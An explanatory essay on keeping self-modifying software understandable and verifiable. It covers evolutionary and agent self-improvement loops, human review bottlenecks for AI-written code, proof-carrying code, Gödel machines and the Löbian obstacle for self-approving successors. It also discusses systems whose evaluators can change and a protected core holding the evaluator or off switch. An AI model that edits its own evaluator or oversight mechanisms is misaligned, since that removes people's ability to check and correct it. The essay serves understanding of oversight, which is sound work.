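# Maintaining and Verifying Software That Has Modified Itself Over Many Generations

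## What it means for software to modify itself over many generations

Self-modifying software changes its own code or writes the code of the version that will replace it. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. IBM's SSEC, demonstrated in 1948, could already alter its own instructions. For decades such changes were mostly small, and programmers planned them in advance. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can write both prose and code, have made more kinds of change possible. A model can propose a change to a program, tests can determine whether the change is kept, and the new version can become the starting point for the next change. Each such round is a generation, and the chain of versions from the original program to the present one is a lineage.

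After many generations of self-modification, code may differ greatly from its original design, a gap called drift. The people who run the software are still responsible for repairing it when it fails, adapting it when their needs change, and explaining to customers or regulators what it does. How they can keep doing this is disputed.

### The loop

Most systems of this kind have four parts. The task code does the work the system exists to do. The modifier writes changes to the system. The evaluator is the set of tests, scores or judges that decides whether a new version stays. The archive stores earlier versions, with their changes and scores. In each generation, the modifier takes a version from the archive, looks at how it performed and writes a changed one. The evaluator then runs the new version, and the archive stores its record.

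In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) ran such a loop on agent code, the ordinary program around a language model that holds its prompts, tools and workflow. The code started as a single 49-line file with a short prompt, one tool for running commands and a simple loop. In each of the first five generations, the agent attempted sixty tasks from five benchmarks (fixed, scored sets of test problems). Then the same model, running on the same code in a fresh session, read the records of those attempts and rewrote the code. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, the file grew to 430 lines after five generations and 524 after seven. The additions cut off overlong outputs, compressed the agent's history and had a separate reviewer check its work. On tasks not used in the loop, the five-generation version scored about five points above the original.

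The evaluator in this experiment accepted a new version if it completed a trial run with a dummy model, changed nothing outside the agent code, contained at least one real edit and stayed within a limit on added lines. The version did not have to beat its parent. The modifier used scores to decide what to fix, but no score could block a change. Acceptance therefore means only that a version passed the evaluator's checks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest performer of the four models, the version produced by five generations of accepted changes scored below the 49-line original.

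Systems also differ in which versions they keep. Xu's system carries forward one current version and a file of notes. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep a branching archive in which any stored version can become a parent. A version's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working descendants it already has. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a single line of versions is easy to audit but often gets stuck when an early structural choice constrains later edits.

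### A small example

Suppose a librarian writes a program that runs at one o'clock every night, checks the catalogue for overdue books and emails the borrowers. It is forty lines long, and she knows every line. She then gives it to a modifier, with an evaluator that counts missed reminders, complaints and late emails.

In the first generation, the modifier detects that on some nights the catalogue does not respond and no reminders go out. It changes the program to save each night's list and use the last saved one when the catalogue does not respond, which reduces missed reminders to zero.

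The old list causes complaints because it includes people who have since returned their books. In the second generation, the modifier holds every reminder for 26 hours, long enough for the next night's list to arrive, and cancels it if the loan is no longer listed. Complaints fall, but reminders now arrive a day late. The third generation therefore starts the process sooner by treating every book as due one day before its real date. The emails go out on the right morning again, and every score is as good as it has ever been.

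Each step was sensible, but a newcomer who opens the file now finds a program that subtracts a day from every due date and then waits 26 hours, and cannot tell from either line that a catalogue sometimes failed to respond. The library may have replaced that catalogue since. If the newcomer deletes only the wait, borrowers get overdue notices on the day the book is due, and deleting only the subtraction makes the notices late. The program also has a fault that no test covers. Someone who renews a book on its last day still has the loan, so the program does not cancel the reminder, and the borrower gets an overdue notice despite renewing on time. The librarian's original program did not have this fault. The modifier wrote the lines responsible over three sessions, all of which have ended. An hour with the archive would be enough to work this out after three generations, but it might not be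 after three hundred.

### Four kinds of self-modification

The phrase covers quite different things, and they differ in which part of the loop changes.

Some programs overwrite their own instructions while running. For example, the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, ships as one file for each major type of processor and patches itself in memory at startup to suit the exact chip it finds. Only the running code changes. The stored source stays the same, so every startup begins from the same place and there are no generations or drift. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) ranks plain modification as the lowest of three levels, below self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. At the highest level, a system also gets better at improving itself.

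Evolutionary search works in generations. A system keeps a population of programs, varies them, scores the variants and breeds new ones from those that score well. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced, a language model writes the variants, automated evaluators score them and a database chooses which ones feed the next round. Here the task code changes, while the modifier and the evaluator stay as engineers built them. Google Cloud says one AlphaEvolve program, which schedules jobs in data centres, recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system's algorithms are used across critical parts of the company's infrastructure. Google Cloud also offers the method to customers, who supply the scoring function and deploy the resulting code.

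A third kind is the agent that edits its own agent code. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time t as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ). θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and Σ for everything around them: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Here θ stays fixed and Σ changes. Since the agent is also the modifier, a change to its tools changes how it will write the next change. The earlier Darwin Gödel Machine took its instructions for self-improvement from a fixed routine. Zhang and colleagues opened the whole modifier to editing, though in their main experiments the agent could not change the evaluation or the rule for choosing parents. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists one system, RQGM, that allows its evaluator to change between phases of a run. Most of this is still research,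 though Ren and colleagues see such agents moving into deployed products. Hao Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that nobody has yet shown reliably accelerating improvement.

Finally, an AI company can have its model write code that it uses to build the model's successor. The code for training and testing changes first, then the weights that training produces, and the new model becomes the next modifier. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models, has already sped up part of Gemini's training, and Anthropic publishes figures on how much of its code its own models write. People still direct the work and decide what to train, so it matches what Yampolskiy calls indirect recursive improvement. In the direct kind, the system makes every modification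 itself.

Yampolskiy also asked what the "self" refers to once a system has replaced most of its source code. For the person responsible, the self is in practice the lineage, because the library's borrowers do not care how many of the original forty lines survive.

### Lehman's laws

Teams of programmers produced drifted code long before language models did. In 1968 IBM asked Meir Lehman, an engineer, to investigate how the company wrote software. *On the evolution of Lehman's Laws* (Godfrey and German, 2013) recounts that he found productivity rising by the measures the programmers used, lines written per day and unit tests passed, while the developers seemed to be losing sight of the product as a whole. In 1974 Lehman proposed three laws of software evolution based on the history of IBM's OS/360 operating system, and by 1996 there were eight.

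Two of Lehman's laws of software evolution matter most here. The law of continuing change holds that a program in use must keep adapting or it becomes less and less satisfactory. The law of increasing complexity holds that a program grows more complex and harder to change as people modify it, unless someone works to keep the complexity down.

Lehman later restricted the laws to E-type programs, which are part of some human activity, like the library's reminders. An S-type program, such as a routine that sorts a list, follows from an exact, fixed specification, and a proof can settle whether it is correct. A P-type program falls in between, because its problem is exact but solving it exactly would take too much computation, so the program approximates. An E-type program has no complete specification, partly because nobody can foresee everything in its surroundings and partly because installing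 it changes those surroundings. Lehman concluded, "No E-type program can ever be relied upon to be correct." A large E-type program may still contain many S-type routines.

Later studies support the first law, continuing change, more than the second, increasing complexity. Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*, reviewed the literature and found that every major study of open-source software confirmed continuing change and continuing growth, while most contradicted increasing complexity. *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (2013) tested all eight laws on 705 releases of nine open-source projects and found that only continuing change and continuing growth held for every project. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) summarises a study of 108 small projects, in which structural complexity stayed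 level in 53, rose in 38 and fell in 17. Researchers also disagree about how fast systems grow over time. Sousa, Bigonha and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of internal dimensions in object-oriented software*, cite findings of steady, rising and falling growth rates.

How much this weakens the second law depends on what the studies measured. Several tracked size and reasoned that if growth did not slow, change could not be getting harder. But a project can also grow because more people join it. In Linux, Herraiz and colleagues explain, average complexity per function fell because developers kept adding small functions. Size can also overstate complexity. Godfrey and German point out that device drivers make up more than 60% of the Linux source but interact with the rest of the system only through a narrow interface. Another supposed counterexample is the Mozilla browser, whose parts became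 less entangled after a redesign and stayed that way, but the law makes an exception for this kind of work. Lehman and his co-authors later said that they meant "law" as social scientists use the word. That seems about right, since complexity does not have to rise, and whether it does depends a good deal on whether anyone works to prevent it.

In a self-modifying system, that work gets done only if some part of the loop requires it, and a task score does not reward simpler code. Xu added the limit on new lines after early runs without one, in which the code accumulated patterns that helped only with single tasks. Another of Lehman's laws, conservation of familiarity, holds that people's need to keep their knowledge of a system up to date restrains its growth. The evidence for this in human projects is mixed, and an automated modifier keeps making changes whether or not people have caught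 up. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that some projects developing the code around coding agents published more than two releases a day, and that this pace did not consistently improve the agents.

### Understanding, verification and maintainability

People who worry about drifted code want different things. Some want to understand it, meaning that a person can say what each part does and why it is there. Others want to verify it, meaning to show by proof or tests that it meets its specification. Still others want it to be maintainable, meaning that someone other than the author can, with reasonable effort, correct and extend it without breaking it.

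In practice, one of these can occur without the others. AlphaEvolve also proposed a change to an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's chips, and VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that the chip designers validated it for correctness. The circuit's required output is defined exactly, so such a check could succeed even if nobody knew why the search had found that change. Engineers can read and interpret the short scheduling program for the data centres, but no specification fully states what a good schedule for next month's jobs would be. The library program passes all its tests, and a patient reader could learn it in an afternoon, but neither of its two odd lines can be removed without removing the other.

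Maintainability may still matter when no person edits the code. *Disposable Implementations* (2026) reports an informal experiment by Edwards-Alexander, who restructured a 17,000-line file that agents had written. Afterward, the same change required 83% fewer input tokens, the units of text a model reads. This is only one change to one file, but it suggests that tangled code is harder for agents to change too. *Disposable Implementations* also warns that agents may make code easier to write without making it equally easy to change safely. It cites Piccoli's remark that software "becomes legacy immediately upon creation" when an agent makes detailed design decisions and does not communicate them, because neither the developer nor the agent then acquires the understanding needed to change it later.

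### Two questions and five views

Code that has drifted may be hard to audit. In an audit, people or tools they trust examine what the code does and why. Tests alone can cover part of what it does, but the reasons behind it may survive only in the archive, if at all. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) also cites studies in which large volumes of agent-written changes wore reviewers out.

In self-diagnosis, a system finds its own faults and judges which remedy is best. Can people trust it to choose the safest and most reliable way to reach the goal they assigned? The library's modifier found a real fault every time, and each remedy passed the evaluator's checks, but the borrower who renewed on the last day still got the wrong email.

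The literature contains five views on how to stay responsible for such software, and a person can hold more than one. The most traditional is that people must continue to understand the code, however fast it changes. Another is that each change must come with a proof that the new version is correct. Those who build evolutionary systems tend to think that tests, selection among many versions and a full record are enough. Some would go further and let the software diagnose and check itself, since it can read its own code faster than any reviewer. The fifth view is that the software must not be able to modify a fixed core of the system, which might hold the evaluator or the off switch.

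## The view that people must go on understanding the code

The oldest of the five views is that nobody can be responsible for software that nobody understands. Tests show that a program worked in the cases someone thought of. When it fails in some other case, a person has to find the cause, choose a repair and explain both to the people affected. On this view, only someone who knows how the program works and why it came to be that way can do this. The best arguments for this view come from two essays written decades before language models.

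### The theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge in the programmers' heads, not the program text. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. For example, someone who has the theory of Newtonian mechanics knows the formula for force and can also see how the same laws apply to a pendulum and a planet.

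A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of code deals with and why that code is written as it is. When someone asks for a new feature, the programmer can also see which existing part of the program it resembles, and therefore where it belongs. Naur thought that no document could fully convey any of this.

One of his examples is a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into machine instructions. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had group A's annotated code, full documentation and personal advice, but in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. Group A's members saw the problem instantly and could suggest simple solutions within the existing structure.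 Other programmers later took over without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

His other example is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it full time for years, since it was being designed. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. The programmers who ran particular installations had the documentation and full guidance, yet regularly ran into problems that the fault-finders could easily solve.

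The documents in these two cases from experience may just have been poor, so the cases cannot show that no document would have been good enough. Naur also argued from principle that documents cannot be enough. Changing a program well depends on noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and he held that people cannot write down criteria for this, just as they cannot for recognising a face or a tune.

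Naur concluded that a program lives only as long as a team that has its theory controls the changes to it. When that team dissolves, the program is dead, even if it still runs and produces useful results. This becomes apparent when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to revive a program from its documentation alone. He then softened this a little, advising that revival be attempted only in exceptional situations, because it is costly and the new team's theory may not match the existing program text.

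### Ignorant surgery

*Software Aging* (1994), by the software engineer David Parnas, argues that software ages partly because its owners fail to update it as users come to expect more, and partly because the updates damage it. Parnas called this damage "ignorant surgery". A designer usually starts with a simple concept, and anyone who knows the concept can find the places that a change must touch. People who do not know it make changes that contradict it, and readers then have to know both the original rules and the exceptions. After many such changes, neither the original designers nor the people who made the changes understand the program.

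The maintainers also tend to feel they have no time to update the documentation, so it misleads whoever comes next. Changes take longer and introduce more faults. Parnas mentions cases from the industry's early years in which correcting one error introduced, on average, more than one new error.

Parnas was more hopeful than Naur about written records. He thought most documentation fails because it is badly organised, incomplete and imprecise, and that a mathematical notation could fix this. He once asked an undergraduate to document a program that no longer worked and whose author had left the country. The student was not asked to look for bugs, but had to examine every routine carefully, and suggested changes that got the program working again, even though it was dead by Naur's definition. Parnas does not give the program's size, so this may be only weak evidence about a system of 200,000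 lines, but it does count against Naur's "strictly impossible" claim.

### When the authors are programs

Both essays are about human programmers, and self-modification makes the problem they describe worse. A human team usually changes a few members at a time, so newcomers can work beside someone who already has the theory, which is how Naur thought they should acquire it. A modifier built on a language model may start every session afresh, as Xu's did, with only the code and stored records. When it does, the team in Naur's sense dissolves after each generation and the next generation has to begin by attempting a revival, so every change is what Parnas would call surgery by someone new to the program.

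Suppose, for example, that the librarian had been the one to notice that the catalogue sometimes failed to respond to the reminder program at one o'clock. She knows that the program exists to write to people who have an overdue book that morning, so she would probably have told it to try again at two. That takes a few lines and needs no saved list or 26-hour wait. The modifier's repair also brought missed reminders down to zero, so counting them would not distinguish the two repairs. Naur argues that a program can usually be changed correctly in many ways, and that only someone with the theory can see which changes fit the program and which are patches.

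His argument is weaker where it claims that only people can have theories. He reasoned that rules cannot capture the relevant similarities, so only a person with knowledge of the world can see them. But language models learn similarities from examples, without written criteria, and a model may well have something like a theory of a program while a session lasts. This is little help to the person in charge, who may have to answer a customer's question about the program months after that session has ended.

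### What an auditor does

The purpose of an audit is to rebuild enough of the theory for someone to take responsibility for the program. An audit has four steps, and the reminder program is small enough to illustrate all of them.

The auditor first works out what the program is for and why each part is there. The evidence may be a specification, the notes stored with each change, old complaints or the memory of whoever asked for the change. In the library's case, the auditor could explain the 26-hour wait by finding an archived note that borrowers had complained about notices for books they had already returned.

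The auditor then traces data and control. Tracing data means following a value, such as one book's due date, from the catalogue through the subtraction and the wait to the email. Tracing control means working out which conditions send the program down which path. For example, if the catalogue does not respond one night, the program takes the dates from the saved list.

Once the paths are laid out, the auditor can look for assumptions, meaning what must be true of the world for each path to give the right result. One is that the next night's list will arrive within 26 hours. Another is that anyone who still has the loan has kept the book too long, and the auditor finds the fault with last-day renewals by questioning this assumption.

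The last step is to predict the effect of a change, make the change on a copy and compare the result with the prediction. An auditor who understands the program will predict that deleting the wait makes it send overdue notices on the day the book is due. If the copy does something else, the auditor has misunderstood part of the program and must go back to tracing.

When no record of intent exists, the first of these steps fails, because the code shows that the program waits 26 hours but not why. Tracing still works, since it needs only the code, and tools can do much of it. The other two steps work only in part. The auditor can see that the program depends on the wait, but not whether someone chose 26 hours because of the catalogue or because of a mail server that the library has since replaced. The auditor therefore cannot tell whether the reason still holds. The auditor can also predict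 that removing the wait will change when emails go out, but not whether the change would undo a repair that someone needed. The auditor can always guess at a reason, but several guesses usually fit the same line of code.

### How much code there is to read

Even with perfect records, a person can audit only so much code in a day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that as of May 2026 the company's model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The paper also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

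Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent one hour a day on careful review. If the amount to review has grown eightfold, in step with the amount merged, the same care now takes eight hours, a whole working day. If the engineer still spends only one hour, code that used to get an hour of attention gets seven and a half minutes. The hour is invented for illustration, and some of the additional code is surely quick to read. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But a reviewer has to read the unproductive lines too. This estimate may even understate the loss of attention, because engineers in 2024 also learned much of the codebase by writing it, and review hours don't include that learning.

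Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and reports in the same article that review has already become "a new bottleneck" inside the company. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, described the same shift in a team at Google in April. The load is growing elsewhere too. According to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, agents started over 40% of all pull requests (proposed changes awaiting acceptance) in September 2026 on GitHub, the largest site where programmers store and share code, up from 17% in March.

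Google's figures seem more reassuring. In April, the company said that AI generates three quarters of its new code (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026) and that human developers then review it (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research and development, "but humans remain involved". By Google's measure, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

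The two companies' figures do not conflict, because they measure different things. Anthropic's 80% is the share of lines written by a model, while Google's 88% is the share of changes that involved a person. A change written entirely by a model on an engineer's instructions would count towards both. Google's figure does not show whether people understand the code, as this view requires, because someone can direct a change with one sentence and never learn how the result works.

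### What people who hold this view propose

Their remedies either reduce what a person has to understand or slow the loop down until people can keep up.

Small modules reduce it. Parnas recommends listing the kinds of change that are likely, then confining each decision that might change to one small part of the program. In the library's program, all the code for reaching the catalogue would sit in one module, and the rest of the program would get tonight's list from that module. A modifier dealing with a catalogue that fails to respond would have an obvious place to work, and an auditor could check the repair without reading the part that writes emails. The method depends on foreseeing the changes, which Parnas admits people can do only imperfectly. It also needs a rule that the modifier may not bypass a module, because adding new code is usually easier than altering old code.

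Recording the reasons for each change deals with the step of the audit that otherwise fails. Parnas's rule is that work without documentation is not finished, and an evaluator could enforce a version of it by rejecting any change submitted without a statement of the problem, the assumptions and the alternatives considered. A language model can write such a statement with very little effort. If Parnas is right, a good enough record will carry the design from one generation to the next, but if Naur is right, some of the design will be lost each time, however much the modifier writes. A modifier can also write a plausible reason that is wrong, so an auditor has to spend time checking the recorded reasons against the code.

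Limits on the rate of change protect that time. Parnas wanted the whole industry to slow down and organisations to give a reviewer or a department the power to veto changes that save time now but cause serious problems later. A self-modifying system could have a numerical limit. If a reviewer can properly understand 400 lines a day and a typical generation changes 100, the loop may run four generations a day and must then wait. This slows development, which will put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors set no such limit.

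When code has already drifted, the remaining remedy is to rewrite it for clarity. Parnas would restructure the sections worth saving and remove the rest. Naur would rather discard the text of a dead program and let a new team solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more than a revival and possibly less. Language models have since made rewriting much cheaper. But Naur thought the benefit lay in what the team learned by solving the problem. If a model does the rewriting, people still have to read the new code to understand it, although it is clearer.

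### Must a person read every line?

Many programmers now think this view relies too much on reading. Two years before writing *The Code Nobody Reads*, Addy Osmani (2026) advised people to review every line of code that a model generated. He has since dropped that advice. He writes that every change still needs some review and a person who "owns the decision" to release it, but the review no longer has to be a careful reading of each line, and in some cases another method works better. He was responding to Thorsten Ball, who builds coding agents and had predicted that code review will die. Osmani expects line-by-line reading to disappear for much code. He says he is not neutral, because he helps build a tool that writes code.

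He argues partly that careful reading catches little. Good engineers missed most of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's chat service even though they were looking directly at the changes, and he suspects that code which fails in use often looks fine when read. He thinks reading should be replaced by a set of checks that people can trust as much. How soon a team can rely on those checks depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody read and how hard it is to undo a failure that the checks miss, which for a library that sends a wrong email takes only an apology.

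However, undoing a change tends to get harder over a lineage, because later changes build on earlier ones. The 26-hour wait was easy to undo on the day the modifier added it, but one generation later, undoing only that change would have sent every notice out a day early.

Osmani also cites a 2013 study at Microsoft, in which developers named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But when the researchers sorted 570 comments from code reviews by topic, defects accounted for just 14% of them. In many of the others, reviewers taught a colleague something, shared context or proposed a better approach. He takes this as a warning to anyone who thinks machines can simply take over review, and it fits Naur's account. If much of a reviewer's work is passing on the theory of the program, a team that stops reading code loses a way of sharing that theory, even if its new checks catch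 every bug.

In *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, the programmer Alexandru Nedelcu (2026) argues that people who stop reading and writing code do so at their own risk. He uses language models every day and likes them for tedious work, but he objects that bad design takes months or years to show. He says nobody has a good way to measure maintainability immediately, so developers cannot train a model to write maintainable code, and the only early warning is an experienced engineer's sense that something is wrong.

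Osmani, unlike Nedelcu, regards it as "a pretty good signal" when code passes its tests and runs in production without problems. He is probably right about defects that show quickly. But if Nedelcu is right about the delay, the signal is weak evidence of good design. This matters for self-modifying software because a system that completes one generation a night would build about 180 generations on a bad decision before a six-month delay was over.

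Nedelcu also thinks that people who leave coding to AI will never reach mastery, because they no longer make the choices or learn from the mistakes. He bases this on experience and cites no measurements. Naur's comparison of learning a program to learning a musical instrument, where the student has to play, is a reason to take the claim seriously. He also described fault-finders who had been with their system since its design and did better than people who had only the documents and guidance. But that comparison is about knowledge of one system, and doesn't show what happens to a skilled programmer who stops writing code. One Anthropic employee quoted by the company had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A proper test would ask programmers to find planted faults before and after a long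 period of leaving the writing to a model, and compare their results with those of colleagues who had kept writing code.

The answer matters as much to Osmani's proposal as to Nedelcu's. Under Osmani's proposal, the person who approves a change decides how closely to read it and whether it touches a part of the system that needs extra scrutiny. That person needs to know the system already to decide this well without reading everything.

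## The view that each change must be proved correct

Nobody can read everything written by software that modifies itself quickly, so some people want mathematical proof to replace human review of the code. Each new version would come with a proof that it meets its specification, and a small program would check that proof before the version runs. People would then have to understand the specification and the checker, but not the code.

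The view relies on proofs being much harder to find than to check. Finding a proof can take years, but a program can check it mechanically by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by an allowed rule. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense while looking for a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. He would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

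Drift then no longer matters for any property the proof covers. A proof about the three-hundredth version depends only on the text of that version. If the library demands a proof that its reminder program never alters a catalogue record, the proof has to account for the subtracted day and the 26-hour wait, but nobody has to know why the program contains them.

### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee, at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted an operating system's kernel to run untrusted code safely and at full speed. Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) and Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describe their solution, which requires whoever supplies the code to include a proof that it is safe. In a self-modifying system, the component that makes the changes can supply the proof.

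The receiver of the code begins by publishing a safety policy. In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user's process. An entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A user's code may read both words of its own entry, may write the data word only if the tag is not zero, and may not touch the other entries. If a is the address of the entry, the code can take this for granted:

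rd(a) ∧ rd(a+8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(a+8))

Here rd and wr mean that an address is safe to read or to write.

A program called a verification-condition generator then turns the user's code into one logical statement, working backwards from the last instruction. Suppose the code loads the tag, skips to the end if the tag is zero, and otherwise writes a new data word. The write requires wr(a+8), but it runs only when the tag is not zero, so the requirement becomes tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(a+8). The load adds rd(a), so the full condition is rd(a) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(a+8)). If this condition holds, the code obeys the policy.

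The code's producer proves that the condition follows from the policy and attaches the proof to the code. The proof is easy here because both parts of the condition already appear in the policy. The receiver works out the condition again from the code that arrived and checks the proof against it. If the proof is valid, the code can run any number of times without further checks. For the small network filters that Necula and Lee tested, the receiver's check took between one and three milliseconds.

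Suppose a later generation deletes the tag test to save time. The condition becomes rd(a) ∧ wr(a+8), which does not follow from the policy, so the modifier cannot supply a valid proof and the kernel rejects the code. If someone alters both the code and the proof so that they still match, the altered code also obeys the policy. The receiver has to trust only the policy and the checker, and Necula notes that a simple implementation of the checker's rules fits in a couple of pages.

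Producing the proofs was the weak point, because every loop needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on each pass through the loop, and good invariants are hard to find. Necula doubted that his way of producing proofs would scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers would eventually generate proofs as they translated code.

### The Gödel machine

Proof-carrying code can show that a change is safe, but someone still has to decide whether the change is worth making. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a computer that makes that decision itself. It may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that looks for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

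The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a set of axioms and a proof searcher. The axioms describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, what the initial software is, what each action costs, what people know about the environment and what the goal is. They also include the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. Storing a description of the software inside the software is not circular, since a program can print its own text. The goal is a utility function, typically the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

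u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

In this formula, s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at the present time t, and T is the end of the machine's life. E_μ is the average over the ways the environment might respond.

The proof searcher runs short programs that write proofs. Each program w has a probability P(w) that the designer sets in advance. In phase i the searcher runs every program whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps, so likelier programs get more time and every program eventually gets a turn. These programs can extend a proof only through fixed instructions, which add an axiom, apply a valid rule or record something the machine has observed about its own state. They can also write a candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*. The machine runs *switchprog* only when it has proved this target theorem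 for some time t₁:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The left side is the expected utility if the machine switches to the rewritten software at t₁, and the right side is the expected utility if it keeps its current software and continues searching.

Because the right side includes the value of further search, the machine does not automatically accept the first improvement it finds. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected total reward from 1,000 to 1,010, but further search is likely to find a rewrite worth 1,050 within the hour. Continuing is then worth nearly 1,050, so the target theorem is false and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. If the machine proves the theorem, switching now is better than waiting for anything the present searcher would find later. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. It is optimal only relative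 to the utility function, the axioms and the initial searcher, and the machine must pass over any improvement it cannot prove. The machine does not always need exact utilities, though. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine with negligible extra resources may be easy to justify.

The value of a proof depends on whether its axioms are true. A formal assumption can be false, even if Schmidhuber is right that people can write down any hardware and any assumptions about an environment in formal terms. If an axiom says that the catalogue always responds when it sometimes does not, the machine can produce a valid proof that does not hold for the real library. The library would also have to state how much worse a wrong notice is than a late one. Writing good axioms for one of Lehman's E-type programs, such as the library's, may well be harder than writing the program. The Darwin Gödel Machine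 is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses experiments instead of proofs.

### Löb's theorem

Another difficulty arises when the successor also acts on proofs. Schmidhuber writes that a proof of the target theorem also proves the rewrite good for all the later rewrites it affects. To find such a proof, the machine has to reason about what its successor will do, and often it will know only that the successor does what the successor has proved to be good. It therefore has to infer "this is good" from "the successor has proved that this is good". If the successor uses the same axioms and rules, the machine cannot make that inference in general, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

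Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let □P stand for the statement "T proves P". Löb's theorem is:

If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

The sign ⊢ means "proves". In words, T can prove □P → P ("if T proves P, then P is true") only when T can prove P. So even a reliable system cannot prove □P → P for every P. If T proved it for the false statement 0 = 1, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove 0 = 1.

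The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add the assumption not-P to T. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove P. This is equivalent to proving that T together with not-P is consistent, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency and must be inconsistent. Since adding not-P to T leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

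Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied Löb's theorem to machines that build successors. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents, with similar goals, which approve similar agents in turn. In the simplest case, the parent takes an action only if it has proved in a formal theory T that the action is safe, and the successor follows the same rule. The parent can therefore prove that if the successor takes an action b, then □safe(b), meaning that T proves b is safe. To approve the successor, however, the parent must prove safe(b) for every b that the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, T proves □safe(b) → safe(b) only for actions that T already proves safe, so the parent would have to check each possible action itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

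The parent could do that for a simple successor, but not for a smarter one, which is the case that matters most. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares explained in 2015 that if a system could predict in detail what a smarter successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor. The parent therefore has to reason about the successor in general terms, such as "It does only what it has proved safe." They called this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. They did not expect real systems to act on proofs alone, but they thought that proof was the best available formal model of such reasoning.

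### The descending chain

One repair is to give the parent a stronger system than its successor. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ with an extra axiom for every statement P, namely "if T₀ proves P, then P". Let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on:

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + (□ₙP → P, for every P)

The box □ₙ means "Tₙ proves". Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because each system vouches for a weaker one and never for itself.

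Suppose the original program reasons in T₃. It can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₂, because T₃ has the axiom that whatever T₂ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. This third successor has no weaker system for its own successor to use, so it cannot approve another version on the ground that the version acts only on proofs. It can still do its job and make changes whose effects it can check directly.

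Starting with more levels only delays this. Each version would also be able to prove less than its parent, even though the process is meant to improve the software. Starting at an infinite level does not help either. Logicians number such levels with ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

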